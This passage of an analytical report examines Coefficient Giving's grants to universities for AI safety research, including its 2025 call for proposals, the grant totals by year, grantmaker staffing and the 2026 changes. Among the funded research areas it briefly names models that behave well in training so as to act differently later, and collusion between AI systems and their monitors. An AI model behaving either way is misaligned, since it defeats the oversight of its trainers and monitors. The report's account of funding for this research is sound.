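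- adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a system behave safely and another tries to break it;
- sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that behaves well in training in order to act differently later;
- transparency, or using a model's internal workings to predict and change what it does;
- theory that could justify trust in a system without a full understanding of it;
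- other approaches, including entirely new plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

Coefficient Giving marked eight of the areas as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar. It said that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators were familiar with, and that these were not necessarily the most important.

Researchers first sent in a 300-word application and could expect an answer within two weeks. If invited to continue, they described their plans and budget in more detail, and the funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million. One category was only for academics and covered start-up packages for new faculty members and people still looking for a faculty job. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but applicants asked to revise their proposals had until 15 July.

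The call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for such funding, and Coefficient Giving encouraged people who had barely thought about the subjects to apply. There appears to be no published list of recipients, so the funding that went to academics has to be worked out from individual grants.

The clearest matches are two grants from May 2025, both called "Robust AI Unlearning Techniques". Robust unlearning was one of the 21 areas. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge, for example about virology, from a trained model. Good Ventures lists $584,108 for Carnegie Mellon and $484,000 for Michigan State. The Ohio State award also fits, because it funds research on collusion between AI systems and their monitors. The three grants total about $1.9 million, or 5% of the planned $40 million.

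Three more grants may have come through the call. One is $1.65 million to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety research using computational complexity theory, which would fit the theoretical group. But the university already had an AI safety grant from December 2024, so this one could equally be an extension of existing support. Another is the $2.6 million for computing at Berkeley, a kind of research expense the call covered.

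The third possible match is the $412,500 for Waterloo and Carleton, which the University of Waterloo announced in December 2025, eight months after the deadline. The team will work on systems that coordinate several AI agents, such as those an insurance company might use for underwriting and claims. It plans to collect examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, learn rules from them, and train the coordinating system on those rules to detect privacy leaks, harmful content and system failures. This is closer to ordinary reliability research than to the funder's concern about AI systems with goals of their own.

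Adding these three brings the total to $6.5 million, or 16% of the planned budget. The true total could be higher because the 2025 records are incomplete. Even so, the percentage could be lower because Coefficient Giving may have spent well over $40 million.

### What universities received in 2025

Across all subjects, $27.7 million in direct university grants can be identified for 2025. Sorting them by subject gives a very different picture from 2024:

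| Subject | University grants, 2025 | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and AI trends | $11.7 million | 42% |
| Benchmarks | $5.3 million | 19% |
| Technical safety research | $4.5 million | 16% |
| Computing | $2.6 million | 9% |
| Subject not identified | $3.5 million | 13% |

The benchmark money in the table consists of two grants, Hashimoto's at Stanford and $3.4 million for Dawn Song's cyberattack benchmark at Berkeley. Even if all the unidentified money also paid for benchmarks, they would make up about a third of the total, compared with three quarters the year before. Open Philanthropy was still interested in funding them. In February 2025 it opened a *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations, which covered benchmarks for catastrophic risks, the science of evaluation, and ways to give outside testers access to AI models.

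Three grants make up the governance row: $5.4 million for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, $3.6 million for Neil Thompson's work on AI trends at MIT, and $2,725,000 for a governance laboratory at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The funder's governance team launched its own first call for proposals in 2024. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists law, international governance and the policies of AI companies among its subjects. Applicants again started with a short form.

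The Oxford grant probably didn't come through the governance call. *Request for Proposals*, a listing for that call, gives typical grants as $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so a large one would total about $4 million. Oxford received $1.4 million more than that, which suggests that the funder either made an exception or negotiated the grant directly. The MIT grant continued support that began in 2020. Open calls therefore seem to have mattered less for university governance research than for benchmarks.

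The computing grant at Berkeley is a kind of support that was rare in earlier years. Academic groups can often find students more easily than they can pay for large experiments. The grant gives one laboratory and its affiliates $2.6 million over three years, or about $860,000 a year. That is nearly as much as the average university grant of 2024, and none of it is for salaries. The benchmark grants also included money for computing, but their recipients had promised to produce a particular test.

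Other recent grants pay for activities around research, such as replication and teaching. Good Ventures lists $622,167 for Oxford to replicate studies of language models. Academics rarely get money for replication because journals prefer new results. Open Philanthropy lists $100,000 for a Berkeley course in attacking AI systems. These grants are small, but they suggest that the funder was starting to pay separately for parts of academic work that a single large grant to a research centre would once have covered.

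### Too few people to make grants

For several years, staffing limited how much Coefficient Giving could give to technical research. Daniel Dewey ran the programme at first, and by about 2020 or 2021 it had a team of three plus a colleague working half-time, according to Cotra. All three left for other roles in 2021. For a time nobody was in overall charge. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, handled the largest grants, and Asya Bergal handled smaller ones, including an earlier open call and the PhD fellowship.

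Cotra began making grants in the autumn of 2022. She then spent several months on emergency grants for people, many of them professors, who had lost expected funding when FTX collapsed. She was the only person on her team for most of 2023 and put off open calls because she could not have kept up with the applications. In October 2023 she wrote that technical giving could "pretty readily double or more" with more staff.

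Later events support her explanation. The benchmark call opened soon after Nadeau joined her, and $25 million in grants followed. Peter Favaloro took over the technical programme in late 2024, after a search for a senior outside expert failed. Before the 2025 call, he wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical grants too much over the previous year or two, and that he had hired several junior grantmakers. The team expected to give more than $130 million in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a listing for fellowships on the team, gives a 2025 figure of over $150 million.

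But staff numbers can't be the whole explanation. Cotra noted that technical giving was considerably higher in 2022 and 2023 than in the years before, even though fewer people worked on it. A few large grants can move a lot of money with little staff time. Favaloro said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Berger also blamed disappointing results from past grants.

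The two explanations can be reconciled. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, by Jake Mendel, a member of the technical team, argues that grantmakers encourage proposals as well as judge them. If so, a shortage of staff also causes a shortage of good projects, because there are too few people to write calls for proposals and persuade researchers to change subject. This particularly affects universities, because a professor with a secure job and other funding has little reason to approach an unfamiliar donor, whereas a nonprofit that depends on Coefficient Giving will apply even without a call.

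Judging by the incomplete records, universities benefited less than other recipients from the increase in staff. In 2024 they received about $15 million for benchmarks and evaluations, which would be 38% of the technical team's $40 million. In 2025 the identified university grants for benchmarks, technical research and computing came to $12.4 million, and unidentified ones could raise that to $15.9 million. The higher figure is still only 11% of that year's $150 million. Missing grants may explain part of the difference, but universities would have needed another $41 million on top of the $15.9 million to reach 38% again.

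### What changed in 2026

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 but says it is still short of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from one of its AI teams, says that each new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The usual academic grant is too small for this, since at the 2024 average of about $950,000 per university grant, each new grantmaker would have to make between 32 and 105 of them a year.

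The same post describes a shift from answering applications to deciding which organisations are missing, finding someone to lead them and helping them start. The funder made this change mainly because it thinks important gaps remain for which it hasn't received good applications. The new work takes far more staff time per dollar than an open call, so the funder closed its governance call to free people for it. Academics had been able to apply to that call until January 2026.

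One commenter found the shortage hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions using temporary evaluators who each work for a month or two. The funder's employee replied that some groups want to depend on more than one donor, that extra money for others might not meet the funder's standard, and that some were waiting because nobody had time to investigate them. This last reason confirms the shortage, but the shortage is partly a result of how thoroughly the funder investigates. All five of the commenter's examples were nonprofits, so the exchange doesn't show whether universities could use more money.

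Academics have fewer open routes to Coefficient Giving's money in a year when it has far more to give. The calls for proposals that led to most of the benchmark and technical grants have closed. When Coefficient Giving announced its 2026 total, it also launched Project Tailwind to encourage ambitious new AI safety initiatives, and the technical team's fellows are expected to help found new organisations. A professor could lead one of these organisations, but the money would probably go to it rather than to the university. Schmidt Sciences, whose 2026 call is aimed largely at academics, may replace some of the lost opportunities.

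### Whether university money grew

The fourfold rise from 2023 to 2024 compares the lowest of the last five years with a fairly ordinary one. The table sets university awards beside those to all other recipients:

| Award year | Universities | Universities, without the largest grant | All other recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $20 million | $8 million | $15 million |
| 2022 | $14 million | $0.8 million | $43 million |
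| 2023 | $5 million | $2 million | $65 million |
| 2024 | $20 million | $17 million | $66 million |
| 2025 (partial) | $24 million | $19 million | $85 million |

The funder's listed grants to universities were no higher in 2024 than in 2021, while its grants to other recipients more than quadrupled. University grants were 43% higher in 2024 than in 2022, or about a third lower if the pooled grant of April 2022 went to universities and brought that year's total to $31 million. Between 2023 and 2024, universities accounted for $15 million of the $16 million increase in listed grants. Other recipients' large increases came before and after 2024.

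The 2023 figure is low partly because Coefficient Giving was already inviting benchmark proposals in November 2023 but made the awards in 2024. Comparing two-year totals reduces the effect of such delays. On that comparison, university money fell from $34 million in 2021 and 2022 ($51 million with the pooled grant) to $26 million in 2023 and 2024, including the Texas grant missing from the copy.

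The best evidence of growth is the column that excludes each year's largest grant, such as CHAI's renewal in 2021 and Thompson's grant in 2022. By that measure, universities received about twice as much in 2024 as in 2021, although the total including the largest grants was no higher. The number of recipient universities also jumped from 2023 to 2024, so many more laboratories had a reason to notice the funder.

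But this breadth was not entirely new, since the pooled grant of 2022 had also followed an open call. With that grant included, the 2022 figure in that column is about $17 million, the same as in 2024. The pattern since 2021 fits the timing of the calls better than it fits a steady upward trend. Academics outside the few favoured groups received a good deal of money when Coefficient Giving had invited applications from anyone, and very little in 2023, when it had not.

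The stronger evidence of growth is from 2025. Including the grants missing from the copy, universities received at least $27.7 million that year, 39% more than in 2021 and the most in any year so far on the narrow count. If the pooled grant counts as university money, 2022 is still the highest year, by about $3 million.
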